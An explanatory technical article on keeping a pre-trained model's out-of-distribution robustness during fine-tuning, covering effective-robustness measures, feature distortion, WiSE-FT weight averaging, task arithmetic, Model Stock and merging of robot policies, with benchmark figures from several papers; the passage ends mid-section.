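# Weight-space projection and robustness vectors: keeping a pre-trained model's robustness during fine-tuning

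## What is lost when a pre-trained model is fine-tuned, and how is it measured?

Weight-space methods for robust fine-tuning adapt a pre-trained network to a new task while protecting its accuracy on data unlike the task's training set. They act on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some move the weights partway back to their pre-trained values, as WiSE-FT (2022) does by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Others identify a direction in weight space associated with robustness, or split the change in the weights and discard one part. "Robustness vector" has no settled meaning in this literature, and authors use "projection" for several different operations.

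Pre-training fits a network to a very large and varied dataset, such as captioned pictures or text from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for one task. Let θ0 be all the weights before fine-tuning and θ the weights after it. The update is the difference τ = θ − θ0, which many papers call the task vector. For a single weight matrix W0, this difference is ΔW. Apart from any new output layer, τ contains every change fine-tuning makes to the model, so editing τ might restore what fine-tuning removed.

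In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on held-out data that resemble the fine-tuning set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on data that differ from it in style, source or quality. Fine-tuning reliably raises ID accuracy, but its effect on OOD accuracy depends on the model, the test data and how the effect is measured.

### CLIP on ImageNet

Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions and released in 2021. CLIP can classify a picture without fine-tuning, which researchers call zero-shot use, by comparing the picture with a short text for each class name and picking the closest match. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images in 1,000 categories, makes CLIP better at classifying ImageNet's own test images. Five other test sets use ImageNet's categories but different pictures.

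ImageNet-V2 is a new set of 10,000 photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white drawings, about 50 per class. ImageNet-A has 7,500 ordinary photographs that standard ImageNet classifiers get wrong, drawn from 200 classes. These counts come from *MINT* (2025). ObjectNet varies the pose, background and viewpoint of objects under controlled conditions.

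*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives figures for one common version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, before and after plain fine-tuning on ImageNet:

| Test set | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.35 | 81.30 | +12.95 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.90 | 70.60 | +8.70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.30 | 45.10 | −3.20 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.60 | 65.60 | −12.00 |
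| ImageNet-A | 50.10 | 36.60 | −13.50 |

The fine-tuned figures are easy to reproduce. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), three runs of the same kind average 81.35% on ImageNet, and every OOD score is within half a point of the corresponding score in the table. The same runs score 50.14% on ObjectNet.

ImageNet-V2 behaves differently from the other test sets, and researchers disagree about whether it counts as OOD. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) lists it among the OOD sets. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it as an in-distribution reference, and *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri--Rao Product* (2025) treats it as an updated test set that is not OOD in the same sense as the others. Including V2 changes how large the loss from fine-tuning appears. *The Geometry of Robustness*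 averages V2, Sketch and R, and fine-tuning lowers that average by 2.2 points (from 62.60 to 60.43). Without V2, the average falls by 7.6 points.

All such figures measure robustness to natural differences between pictures, not to deliberate attack. On adversarially altered images, both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model in *The Geometry of Robustness* score practically zero. Each benchmark also fixes the strength of its shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits with little or no noise, then raised the noise in small equal steps. The best ordinarily trained ResNet-50 models (a standard image network) scored 97.4% at the fourth step, 84.0% at the fifth and 54.8% at the sixth. A good score on ImageNet-Sketch may therefore be a poor guide to performance on rougher sketches.

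### When "out of distribution" means another task

Papers on language models use "OOD" differently. Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two base models on worked mathematical solutions and counted six mathematics benchmarks as ID. Their OOD benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, programming, instruction following, open-ended chat and hallucination detection. These benchmarks change the task, whereas the CLIP experiments change only the inputs. A fall in the score is therefore closer to forgetting, and the paper connects it with research on forgetting.

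The losses also vary more from one ability to another. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics raised its score on the MATH-500 problems from 55.07 to 88.27 but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 65.35 to 48.80. On Qwen2.5-7B, trained on a different mathematics set, IFEval stayed at 42.57. Some other abilities improved, with Qwen3-14B-Base gaining over 21 points on the hallucination benchmark and four on MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge test. The plain average of its six OOD scores rose slightly, from 45.5 to 46.4, while the same average for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 30.7 to 29.5. These averages are rough, partly because one of the six, the chat benchmark, uses a different scale. An "OOD gain" therefore means something different in a language-model paper than in an ImageNet paper, even when the same method produces both.

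### Effective robustness as a residual and as a ratio

Raw OOD accuracy has a weakness as a measure of robustness, because better models tend to do better everywhere. Across a large collection of ImageNet classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020 to subtract that prediction and gave the remainder the name effective robustness. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, write it as

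ρ = acc_OOD − β(acc_ID), with β(x) = logit⁻¹[A · logit(x) + B].

The function logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where a straight line would otherwise fit badly. A and B come from a line fitted to the baseline models. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, Andreassen and colleagues obtained A = 0.9225 and B = −0.4896.

With these values, the baseline predicts 55.5% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 68.35%. CLIP reaches 61.90%, so its effective robustness is about +6.4 points. The fine-tuned model scores 81.30% on ImageNet, for which the baseline predicts 70.4% on ImageNet-V2. It reaches 70.60%, so its effective robustness is about +0.2 points. The calculation is approximate because it applies one paper's fit to another paper's accuracies, but the pattern is clear: fine-tuning added 8.7 points on ImageNet-V2 and removed nearly all of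 CLIP's advantage over an ordinary classifier of equal ID accuracy.

Some papers use the same name for a ratio, OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. For CLIP on ImageNet-V2, this ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.87, and the residual also falls. But the two measures can disagree, because the ratio can rise with ID accuracy while the residual stays the same. For example, two models that lie exactly on the baseline, with ID accuracies of 60% and 80%, both have a residual of zero. Their ImageNet-V2 accuracies are 47.1% and 68.8%, so their ratios are 0.79 and 0.86.

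In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026), switching from the ratio to the residual reversed the sign of the correlation between effective robustness and training length. The study trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. One group of 15 runs started from random weights and learned to copy a pre-trained teacher's attention maps, which record how much each patch of an image draws on every other patch. These runs ended between epochs 145 and 300. Under the ratio, effective robustness correlated with the stopping epoch at +0.978, so longer training seemed to make the models more robust. Under the residual, the correlation was −0.56, −0.69 or −0.85, depending on which models supplied the baseline. The models that trained longer did gain OOD accuracy, but more slowly than their ID gains predicted.

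The ranking of methods also depended on the measure used. By the ratio, models that inherited the teacher's weights and were then fine-tuned beat the attention-copying models in all three paired comparisons. By the residual, with all 24 final models as the baseline, two of the three comparisons changed sign. Ponnock computed the residual only at final review, outside the pre-registered plan, and 24 models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3% are a limited basis for fitting a line, so the negative values serve more as a reason for caution than as measurements. When two models have equal ID accuracy, both definitions rank them identically, so those comparisons are the most reliable.

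### The rise and fall of effective robustness

Andreassen and colleagues were early to measure effective robustness throughout fine-tuning instead of only at the end. They took image networks pre-trained on collections of different sizes, up to Google's internal JFT set, fine-tuned them on ImageNet or the small ten-class set CIFAR-10, and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness rose to a peak and then declined while ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising. Networks trained from random weights never showed a comparable rise. Larger networks and larger, more varied pre-training sets gave higher peaks.

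How much effective robustness remained after fine-tuning depended on the test set. One large JFT model lost all of it on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Near their peak effective robustness, the pre-trained models also made different errors from the baseline models. The best one correctly classified about 10% of the ImageNet test images that every baseline model misclassified.

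A model can retain most of its accuracy on an old task and still lose robustness. When a small network pre-trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Andreassen and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of robustness by mixing ImageNet pictures into the training. The network then kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet, but its effective robustness was no higher than without the added pictures. This is one network on one pair of data sets, but it is a reason not to assume that a method that protects old tasks will also protect accuracy under a shift, or the reverse.

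### Distorted features

A year later, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only its last layer, the head. Averaged over their data sets, fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower OOD accuracy (59.3% against 66.2%). Linear probing did better on eight of the ten OOD sets. The exceptions were ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, whose makers had tried to replicate the original test data.

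Their explanation is that, in a network of two linear layers, gradient updates change the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs and leave them unchanged along directions at right angles to those inputs. The head then adjusts to the changed features. A small example, similar to their two-dimensional illustration, shows the consequence. Let each input be a pair (x1, x2) with correct output 2x1 + 2x2, and let the pre-trained feature be x1 + x2, which the model multiplies by a head v that starts at 1. Every training input has x2 = 0.

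Linear probing leaves the feature unchanged and raises v to 2, which makes the model correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning can also change the feature's coefficient on x1, but the coefficient on x2 receives no gradient. With very small steps, v and the x1 coefficient grow together until their product is 2, when each is about 1.41. The model then computes 2x1 + 1.41x2. It is correct on data like the training set, but for the input (0, 1) it gives 1.41 instead of 2.

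For this linear setting, Kumar and colleagues prove that if the pre-trained features are perfect and the head starts at random, fine-tuning has some OOD error throughout training, whereas linear probing ends with none. Early stopping should therefore not close the gap, and it did not on real images. Even when they used OOD test data to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% OOD accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. Starting with a better head should help because the features would then change less. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning reached 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD, better than either method alone.

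The direct evidence for distortion is weaker than the accuracy results. On one animal data set, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but only by about 13%. Some of the loss must also come from the new head, because linear probing loses robustness without changing the features. With CLIP ViT-B/16, linear probing scored 70.6% on ImageNet-R, seven points below the zero-shot figure in the table above (the gap is approximate because the two numbers come from different papers). Andreassen and colleagues likewise report that a linear probe on CLIP has no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

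The starting head may explain another discrepancy. Full fine-tuning took Kumar and colleagues' CLIP model to 81.7% on ImageNet and 52.4% on ImageNet-R. The runs in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, which began from the zero-shot classifier, reached nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but 65.3% on ImageNet-R. This explanation is a conjecture, since batch sizes, learning rates and other settings may also differ. Results for plain fine-tuning therefore vary by about 13 points on ImageNet-R, and the gain from any repair method depends on which version it starts from.

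### A study that found little difference

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) reported a seemingly opposite result in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They compared full fine-tuning, linear probing and five parameter-efficient methods, which train a small number of added or selected weights. OOD accuracy closely followed ID accuracy, and both rose early in training, levelled off, and declined slightly after convergence. OOD accuracy was similar across the methods except for linear probing, which had the lowest at 61%, compared with 73% for full fine-tuning.

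Kumar and colleagues had found the reverse order on a version of the same image collection, DomainNet, with 79.7% for linear probing and 55.5% for full fine-tuning. Several differences in design could explain this. Li and colleagues started from a vision transformer pre-trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, which consists mostly of photographs. They trained it on one of DomainNet's six domains, such as clip art or quick drawings, and tested it on the others. Features learned from photographs may suit drawings poorly, in which case freezing them preserves little of use and prevents the network from learning better ones. Kumar and colleagues' result depends on the pre-trained features being good. Their DomainNet training set was also fairly small, at around 20,000 images, which favours linear probing.

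Li and colleagues also measured something different. They compared strategies by the peak OOD accuracy of each run, which leaves out any later decline. They fit no baseline across models, so they could not measure effective robustness. OOD accuracy can keep pace with ID accuracy in a model that has no effective robustness, and Andreassen and colleagues saw OOD accuracy rise while the residual shrank. Most importantly, Li and colleagues' pre-trained network needed a new classifier before it could do the task, so it had no zero-shot accuracy to lose. The study is good evidence that the choice among fine-tuning strategies often matters little for transfer between visual styles, but it leaves open how much a model like CLIP, which already performs the task, stands to lose.

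### The linear algebra of an update

Researchers use four basic tools to find which parts of ΔW cause the damage. Two small matrices can illustrate all four. Let W0 have the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and let ΔW have the rows (0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0).

The inner product of two matrices multiplies the entries in matching positions and adds the results. It is positive when the matrices point in broadly the same direction and zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles). For W0 and ΔW, it is 4 × 0 + 0 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0 = 0.

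The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For ΔW this gives √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, and for W0 it gives √17, or about 4.1.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into a sum of pieces. Each piece takes one input direction (a right singular vector), stretches it by a factor (the singular value) and sends it to one output direction (a left singular vector). W0 stretches the input direction (1, 0) by 4 and the direction (0, 1) by 1, so the first piece accounts for 16/17, or about 94%, of the squared Frobenius norm. Keeping only the k largest pieces gives the closest matrix of rank k in Frobenius norm, and Bao and colleagues build their method on this fact.

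Orthogonal projection replaces an object with the nearest one in a chosen direction or subspace. The remainder is orthogonal to the projection, so their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the original. A projection matrix P satisfies P = Pᵀ = P², so projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once. Multiplying ΔW on the right by the matrix P with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) projects it onto the input direction that W0 stretches most. The result ΔWP has rows (0, 0) and (0.3, 0), and the residual ΔW(I − P), where I is the identity matrix, has rows (0, 0.4) and (0, 0). Their squared norms are 0.09 and 0.16, which sum to 0.25, the squared norm of ΔW.

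The projection of the update ΔW depends on the reference it is projected onto. Its projection onto W0 as a whole, treated as one long vector, is zero because their inner product is zero. However, 36% of the squared norm of ΔW lies along W0's leading input direction.

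## What is gained by moving part of the way back to the pre-trained weights?

The simplest way to edit an update needs no reference direction: keep a fixed share of the whole update and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call their version WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. They fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and then average each weight with its pre-trained value:

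θ_α = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ.

Since θ = θ0 + τ, the merged weights (1 − α)θ0 + αθ equal θ0 + ατ. Setting α = 0 gives the pre-trained model, α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one, and α = 0.5 keeps half of the change to each weight. The merged model is the same size as the pre-trained or fine-tuned model and takes the same compute to run. Trying a different α requires no further training.

### CLIP between the two endpoints

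Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of CLIP on ImageNet and tested the merged weights at 21 values of α. For the ViT-B/16 version, five of those values gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| α | ImageNet (ID) | Average of the five OOD sets | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.9 | 48.2 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 53.0 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 53.1 | 80.1 | 54.6 | 57.4 |
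| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| 0.75 | 82.6 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 73.9 | 46.0 | 54.3 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 70.9 | 46.3 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 49.6 |

At α = 0.5, the merged model scores higher than both the fine-tuned and zero-shot models on all six test sets. Its OOD average is 9.2 points above the fine-tuned model's and 4.9 points above the zero-shot model's. The fairest comparison is at equal ID accuracy. At α = 0.45, the merged model scores 81.2% on ImageNet, almost the same as the fine-tuned model, and its OOD average is 63.3%, compared with the fine-tuned model's 53.8%.

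Effective robustness falls as α increases. By the same rough calculation as before, the residual on ImageNet-V2 is about +6.4 points at α = 0, +3.8 at 0.25, +1.9 at 0.5, +1.0 at 0.75 and +0.5 at 1. At α = 0.5, the merged model has therefore lost most of CLIP's advantage over ordinary classifiers on this test set, even though its accuracy on the set has risen by almost 11 points.

The best α also differs between test sets. It is 0.7 for ImageNet-V2, 0.4 for ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and between 0.2 and 0.3 for ImageNet-R. Wortsman and colleagues nevertheless recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about future data, and this loses little accuracy. Choosing the best α separately for each measure would add 0.9 points on ImageNet and 0.5 points to the OOD average. The largest gain on a single test set would be 2.4 points, on ImageNet-A. A user would gain less than these figures suggest, because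 they come from choosing α using the test labels.

The halfway point is less reliable for other models. ALIGN and BASIC learned from pictures and captions, as CLIP did. The JFT model learned from labelled images, and Wortsman and colleagues built its zero-shot classifier by matching its labels to ImageNet's by hand. Each cell below gives ImageNet accuracy and then the average over the five OOD sets:

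| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336-pixel images) | 76.6 / 73.3 | 86.2 / 68.6 | 86.8 / 76.9 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| JFT ViT-H | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

OOD accuracy is higher than the fine-tuned model's in every row, but ImageNet accuracy falls by 1.9 points for ALIGN and 2.5 for the JFT model. A larger α suits the JFT model better: at 0.8, its ImageNet accuracy is within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's, and its OOD average is still 2.2 points higher. For BASIC-L, keeping half the update leaves the OOD average 0.7 points below the zero-shot model's, so a user who cared only about OOD accuracy would want a smaller α.

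Averaging also makes results depend less on settings that are hard to choose from ID data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two runs differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the OOD sets. Averaging the weights from the higher-rate run with θ0 did at least as well as changing the learning rate, stopping early or penalising distance from θ0 during training. The only alternative that matched it was a running average of the weights during training.

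### Why averaging weights can work

When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their outputs. Each class score is linear in that layer's weights, so the merged layer gives (1 − α) times the zero-shot score plus α times the fine-tuned score. This averaging helps when the two models make different mistakes and the more confident one is usually right. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a model's highest and second-highest class scores. The gap was larger for the fine-tuned classifier on ImageNet and for the zero-shot classifier under distribution shift. When the two disagreed at α = 0.5, the zero-shot answer prevailed more often on every out-of-distribution test set except ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

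With several layers, the output is no longer linear in the weights, and averaging can fail completely. For example, if a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but their average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Similarly, two real networks that start from different random weights may each learn the task well, yet their average classifies no better than chance.

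A shared starting point usually prevents this. Suppose the same two-weight model starts at (1, 1) and fine-tuning moves it to (1.41, 1.41), where it doubles the input. The midpoint, (1.21, 1.21), multiplies the input by 1.46, close to 1.5, which is halfway between the two functions. Researchers call two networks linearly connected when error stays low along the straight line between their weights. Neyshabur and colleagues found in 2020 that separate fine-tuning runs from one pre-trained network produce linearly connected networks. WiSE-FT relies on a similar property of the line from the pre-trained weights to the fine-tuned ones.

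Along that line, accuracy on ImageNet and the five OOD sets never fell below a weighted average of the parents' accuracies. That average is a useful baseline because choosing at random which parent classifies each image would achieve it. For ViT-B/16, choosing each parent half the time would give 74.8% on ImageNet and about 56% on the OOD sets, compared with 81.7% and 63.0% for the merged model. No theorem guarantees this for deep networks, and Wortsman and colleagues leave the shape of the error surface as an open problem.

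The method also needs a pre-trained model that can already attempt the task. A network with a new, random output layer performs at chance when α = 0, so moving back towards those weights means moving towards a model that can't do the task. This excludes networks like the one in Li and colleagues' study.

Merging can help even when the pre-trained model performs poorly. On iWildCam, a test of recognising animals in photographs from new camera locations, zero-shot CLIP scored 15.5 on a 100-point scale that gives every species equal weight. Fine-tuning raised the score to 39.9, and merging at α = 0.5 raised it to 46.1 while also improving ID performance by 3.7 points over fine-tuning. On satellite images, accuracy in the region with the lowest accuracy was 23.8% zero-shot, 46.0% after fine-tuning and 49.5% after merging, though merging lowered ID performance by 0.3 points.

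### Task arithmetic and the limits of a single factor

The expression θ0 + ατ treats an update as a vector, which one can scale, reverse or add to another. Ilharco and colleagues developed this idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), where they gave the task vector its name. They used three operations:

- Addition uses task vectors from separate fine-tuning runs. The weights θ0 + λ(τ1 + τ2), where λ is a scaling factor, give one model that can perform both tasks.
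- Negation uses θ0 − λτ, which moves the model away from what it learned. For example, one can fine-tune a language model on toxic text and subtract the resulting vector from the original model, so that it produces less toxic text.
- Analogy estimates a vector for a task with few examples of its own. If task A relates to task B as C relates to D, then τ_C + τ_B − τ_A serves as an estimate of τ_D.

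All three operations assume that the vectors start from the same θ0. Addition works best when the vectors are nearly orthogonal. If τ1 and τ2 are exactly orthogonal, adding τ2 leaves the component along τ1 unchanged. Vectors that point in opposing directions partly cancel.

WiSE-FT only scales the update, which shrinks every direction by the same factor. At α = 0.5, the matrix ΔW from the earlier example, with rows (0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0), becomes a matrix with rows (0, 0.2) and (0.15, 0). The part along W0's leading input direction falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the residual from 0.4 to 0.2, so the leading direction still accounts for 36% of the squared norm. Scaling preserves this share for any update and any projection matrix P, because (αΔW)P = α(ΔWP). In the SVD, each singular value is multiplied by α and the singular vectors stay the same.

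Suppose the entry 0.3 carried everything the model had learned about the task and the entry 0.4 caused all the damage. The ideal edit would keep the first and delete the second, giving rows (0, 0) and (0.3, 0). No value of α can do this, because α scales both entries by the same factor. Selective methods try to avoid this by scaling different parts of the update by different factors.

Shrinking every weight change by the same factor need not shrink their effects equally, because networks respond nonlinearly to their weights. This is how half of CLIP's update can give higher ImageNet accuracy than the full update. The CLIP results suggest that using a single factor is a compromise, since ImageNet accuracy is highest at α of about 0.7 and ImageNet-A accuracy at about 0.25. But selective methods also require useful and harmful changes to lie in separate directions, which these results do not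 show.

### Model soups and Model Stock

Averaging can also combine several fine-tuned models without including the pre-trained one. In 2022, Wortsman and another group of co-authors introduced model soups. They fine-tuned many copies of one network with different learning rates, data augmentation and other settings, and averaged their weights. A uniform soup includes every model, while a greedy soup adds a model only if doing so improves accuracy on held-out data. A soup takes no more compute to run than a single network, but preparing it can take dozens of training runs.

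In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) looked for a substitute that needs less compute. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which controls things like the order of the training images. Within each layer, the 50 updates had almost the same length, and the angle between two updates was almost the same for every pair. Averaging more runs improved accuracy. A single model scored 79.72% on ImageNet and 46.37% on average over the five OOD sets. An average of two scored 80.24% and 47.76%, and an average of all 50 scored 80.59% and 48.85%.

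Jang and colleagues treat the average of 50 runs as an estimate of the centre, the point that an unlimited number of runs would average to. Their method, Model Stock, uses two runs and the pre-trained weights to get as near to that centre as possible. The derivation takes one layer at a time and measures all positions from the pre-trained weights. Let u1 and u2 be the two updates, each of length l, and let φ be the angle between them. (Jang and colleagues write this angle as θ, a letter that here denotes weights.) Then

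u1·u1 = u2·u2 = l² and u1·u2 = l² cos φ.

The centre μ is the average of a very large number of updates. Almost all of them come from runs other than the first, and each of those has an inner product of l² cos φ with u1. Therefore u1·μ = l² cos φ, and the same holds for u2. The mean of the two updates is ū = (u1 + u2)/2, which gives

ū·ū = l²(1 + cos φ)/2 and μ·ū = l² cos φ.

Because μ has the same inner product with both updates, the nearest point to it in their plane lies on the line through ū. Call this point tū. It is the orthogonal projection of μ onto that line, so

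t = (μ·ū)/(ū·ū) = 2 cos φ/(1 + cos φ).

The merged layer is W0 + tū. If the two runs produce identical updates, φ = 0° and t = 1, so the method keeps the whole update. If the updates are orthogonal, t = 0 and the layer returns to its pre-trained weights. The angle measures how much of an update different runs share and how much depends on the random seed.

At φ = 60°, cos φ = 0.5 and t = 1/1.5 = 2/3. The merged layer keeps two-thirds of the mean update, so it is an equal average of the pre-trained weights and the two fine-tuned versions. If each update has length 1, a single run lies 0.71 from the centre, the mean of two runs lies 0.50 away, and the Model Stock point lies 0.41 away. Including the pre-trained weights in the average therefore brings the layer as close to the centre as including a third run would.

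This angle is realistic. Scaling the mean by t also multiplies its squared distance from the centre by t. Jang and colleagues report distances of 9.19 for a plain average of two runs and 7.62 for Model Stock. The ratio of their squares implies an average t of about 0.69, which corresponds to an angle of about 58°.

The angle varies by layer. It is smaller for the classifier and for bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), so these keep more of their updates than the large attention and feed-forward matrices. In a test on ViT-B/32, one angle for the whole network gave 79.69% on ImageNet and 46.40% OOD, while a separate angle for each layer gave 80.12% and 48.84%. Model Stock is therefore more selective than WiSE-FT, though it still shrinks the update equally in all directions within a layer.

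For their main results, Jang and colleagues merged the two runs after every epoch and continued training from the merged weights. These were the ViT-B/32 scores in 2024, with the OOD average covering all five sets:

| Method | ImageNet (%) | OOD average (%) | Fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.34 | 48.51 | 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.35 | 47.03 | 1 |
| Uniform soup | 79.76 | 52.08 | 48 |
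| Greedy soup | 80.42 | 50.83 | 48 |
| Model Stock | 79.89 | 50.99 | 2 |

Model Stock falls between the two soups on both measures, with one twenty-fourth of the training. On the larger ViT-B/16, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 82.8% to 84.1% and average accuracy on four OOD sets (excluding ObjectNet) from 57.7% to 62.4%. Longer training with stronger data augmentation gave 85.2% on ImageNet but only 60.1% OOD. For ViT-L/14, the paper's results table lists Model Stock at 87.7% on ImageNet and 73.5% OOD, compared with 87.1% and 68.0% for plain fine-tuning, but its introduction gives 87.8% and 74.9% for Model Stock.

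On the same four OOD sets, WiSE-FT with ViT-B/16 at α = 0.5 averages 64.4% accuracy, two points above Model Stock, but its ImageNet accuracy is 2.4 points lower. This comparison is rough because the training set-ups differ. The two methods can also be combined. On ViT-B/32, applying WiSE-FT to the Model Stock weights gave a better trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy than applying it to a soup.

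Jang and colleagues attribute Model Stock's gains to its closeness to the centre. That explanation fits the ImageNet scores better than the OOD scores. In a version that merges only once, after training, the merge of two runs scored 50.4% on OOD accuracy at a distance of 7.62 from the centre. The merge of four runs was closer, at 5.16, but scored 49.8%, and the estimated centre scored only 48.85%. The extra OOD accuracy therefore seems to come from moving back towards the pre-trained weights.

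Their maps of test error support this reading. The best points for out-of-distribution data lay on the line between the centre and the pre-trained weights, and they were nearer the pre-trained end for harsher shifts such as ImageNet-A. The coefficient t estimates the share of an update that survives a change of random seed, which may not be the best share to keep for a particular shift. Model Stock also needs a second training run, which the later method MonoSoup does not need.

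### Merging robot policies

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later applied the same formula outside image classification, to robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction into movements. They describe their method, RETAIN, in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

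On a real robot arm, the researchers started from π0-FAST-DROID, a policy trained on 76,000 recorded episodes and further data from the company Physical Intelligence. They taught it to wipe a whiteboard with about 50 demonstrations and to put plates in a drying rack with about 100. All the demonstrations for a task came from a single setting. In simulation, they started from a related policy, π0, which they had trained on 117 tasks, and taught it three more with about 45 demonstrations each.

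They then tested the policies with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and camera positions, using one altered scene to choose α and two others for the test. On the real robot, the other fine-tuning methods succeeded 70 to 80% of the time in the original setting but only 30 to 50% on average in the altered scenes. In the altered scenes, the merged policies succeeded more than 60% of the time on the plate task and close to 80% on the whiteboard task, better than both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned policy. The merged policies were also competitive with the other methods in the original setting.

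These percentages are less precise than the ImageNet figures because each evaluation had only ten trials. Partial progress earned partial credit, such as 0.2 for picking up the eraser. With ten pass-or-fail trials and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error would be 16 points. The gap between merged and ordinary policies is large enough to be convincing across both tasks, but small differences between versions of the method could be due to chance.

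Yadav and colleagues also tested old skills on the real robot, and report that the merged policies performed as well as the pre-trained one on 44 tasks. Each task was a single trial, and together they covered 17 different instructions in nine scenes. Two of the instructions, putting a plate in a dish rack and cleaning a whiteboard, closely resemble the new tasks, but only four trials used them. The policies retained old skills best when the fine-tuning data also included examples from pre-training.

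Merging helped less in simulation, where the base policy was pre-trained on only about 5,300 episodes. To test whether the amount of pre-training mattered, Yadav and colleagues repeated the plates experiment with three real-robot policies pre-trained on increasing amounts of data. The advantage of merging grew with the amount of data in altered scenes but hardly changed in the original setting. This supports the view that merging recovers abilities the pre-trained model already has, though the evidence comes from one task.

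The simulated policies also show how merging fails when the pre-trained model cannot do the task. With α close to zero, they almost never succeeded in altered scenes, whereas CLIP at α = 0.05 already outperformed its zero-shot version. The best values were between 0.7 and 0.9 in simulation, while 0.5 usually worked well on the real robot. A user therefore needs some altered scenes to tune α, and Yadav and colleagues list this tuning as a limitation.

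In one simulated task, fine-tuning with a lower learning rate did not achieve the same result as merging. It preserved more of the old skills but performed worse on variations of the new task. The path of the weights during fine-tuning also curved sharply, so a point on the straight line between start and finish differs from any model saved during training. This is consistent with Wortsman and colleagues' finding that early stopping works less well than merging.

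Merging can also be repeated as a policy learns new skills. Yadav and colleagues taught the real robot the plates task, merged at α = 0.5, then trained the merged weights on the whiteboard task and merged again. The second merge halves only the new update, because both sets of weights being averaged already include the first merged update. The final policy did better on both tasks, in familiar and altered scenes, than a policy trained on the same sequence with pre-training data mixed in but no merging.

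Another experiment in simulation set α separately for the policy's vision encoder, its language model and the module that produces the movements. Performance in altered scenes depended most on the language model's α, and on the mugs task it was highest when that value was 0.8. Keeping the full updates to the other two parts worked best. Across the three simulated tasks, moving only the language model part of the way back to its pre-trained weights worked about as well as doing so for the whole network.

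## Can robustness be isolated as a vector of weights?

The simplest candidate for a robustness vector is the update with its sign reversed, θ0 − θ = −τ. Adding a fraction β of it to the fine-tuned model gives

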